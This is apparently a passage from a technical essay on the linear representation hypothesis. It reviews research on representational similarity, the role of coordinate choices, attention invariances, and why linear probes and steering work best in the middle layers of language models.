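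Real models' predictions are at best similar, and similar predictions don't guarantee linearly related activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, construct pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close but whose activations no matrix can relate. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, the positions of the wrong answers' vectors hardly affect its predictions, so the two models can arrange them differently. Networks trained to classify small photographs showed the same problem. Nielsen and colleagues found more similar representations in wider networks, but only on artificial data. Language models are often uncertain about the next token, which should constrain their geometry more, though the proof doesn't guarantee this.

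### Which differences count?

These results treat two representations as equivalent if a matrix converts one into the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that every claim about linearity depends on such a choice. A "group action" is the set of changes to the activations that one regards as mere changes of description. They compare three:

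| Changes allowed | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Parallel offsets, what a linear probe can read, number of dimensions |
| Rotation and uniform scaling, plus a shift | Also angles and cosines |
| Rotation, plus a shift | Also lengths and distances |

If a probe can detect French, a probe can still do so after any of these changes. French and informality may not stay orthogonal after the changes in the first row, and the right steering strength stays the same only under those in the last. The choice of coordinates can even affect a probe's training, because stretching them changes the effect of a penalty on large weights.

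Yao and colleagues give the example of a study on refusal that added a difference-of-means vector to the activations at its full length and also removed the activations' component along that vector. The study reported both results as evidence for a single direction, but the vector's length matters only for the addition.

An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at others by taking dot products. In the basic design, one can multiply all queries by any invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose without changing any prediction. This can change the cosines between query vectors, so those cosines are not determined by what the model computes. This particular objection does not apply to cosines in the residual stream.

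The training objective alone can therefore explain why offsets are parallel, but not the angles between concept directions, which is why Park and colleagues had to choose an inner product. Explaining why unrelated concepts are orthogonal, or why the directions for reading and steering a concept coincide, requires something else, such as gradient descent, which Jiang and colleagues use.

### The proofs and the experiments concern different layers

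The softmax arguments don't apply to earlier layers. An activation m at layer 15 affects the output through a nonlinear function F, with h = F(m). Even if changing the language always adds the same vector to h, it doesn't necessarily add the same vector to m each time.

Yet according to Lee and colleagues, true and false statements separate best in the middle layers, where probes for the Othello board also make the fewest errors and interventions on sentiment and political perspective have the largest effects.

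Some of this contrast may come from the measurements. Steering would work best in the middle layers even if features were equally linear everywhere, because a vector added late has few layers left to act on it. For places and dates in Llama-2, probe accuracy levelled off about halfway through the network rather than peaking there. A probe may also do worse at the last layer because the model has discarded the feature rather than stored it nonlinearly. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes at every layer would help separate these possibilities.

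Lee and colleagues cite only three studies for the finding that non-linear representations are most common at the last layer. One of them, the study of addition, examined the number helix mainly in GPT-J's intermediate layers.

*Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three models on a benchmark of text-embedding tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent. The paper suggests that middle layers do better because they have discarded low-level noise but kept most of the useful information. Lee and colleagues note that this explains why the middle layers are more informative, but not why their information is linear.

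*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) deleted and swapped layers and proposed that models work in four stages. They first combine tokens into larger units, then build up features of the text, turn these features into predictions, and finally remove unneeded features that would add noise to the prediction. Probe accuracy rises during the second stage, although the model makes little progress toward predicting the next token.

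If this is right, the proofs and the experiments may be about different features. The proofs concern concepts that distinguish possible next tokens, such as the gender of the next word. Most probes test for properties of the text so far, such as whether a statement is true, and the last layers may remove information about those properties. Features of the next token should then stay linearly readable through the last layer, while features of the earlier text become harder to read.

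The theory of Yang and colleagues covers intermediate layers but doesn't predict a peak in the middle. In their deep linear networks, the cosine between offsets moves steadily from its value in the inputs to its value in the last layer. If the cosine is 0 in the inputs and 0.9 in the targets, it reaches 0.63 in the last layer of a network with one hidden layer and 0.84 in one with five. The cosine also increased with depth in DINOv3, an image model. In language models, the next token may be a less orderly target than the labels in Yang and colleagues' examples, but this would at most make the cosine fall steadily with depth.

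For the middle layers, the main remaining argument is that linear features are easy to read. Dozens of later attention and MLP layers read an activation halfway through the network, and each starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so many of them could use a feature stored as a direction. One could test this by training models that differ only in how many later layers can read a given activation, and comparing how linear their features become.
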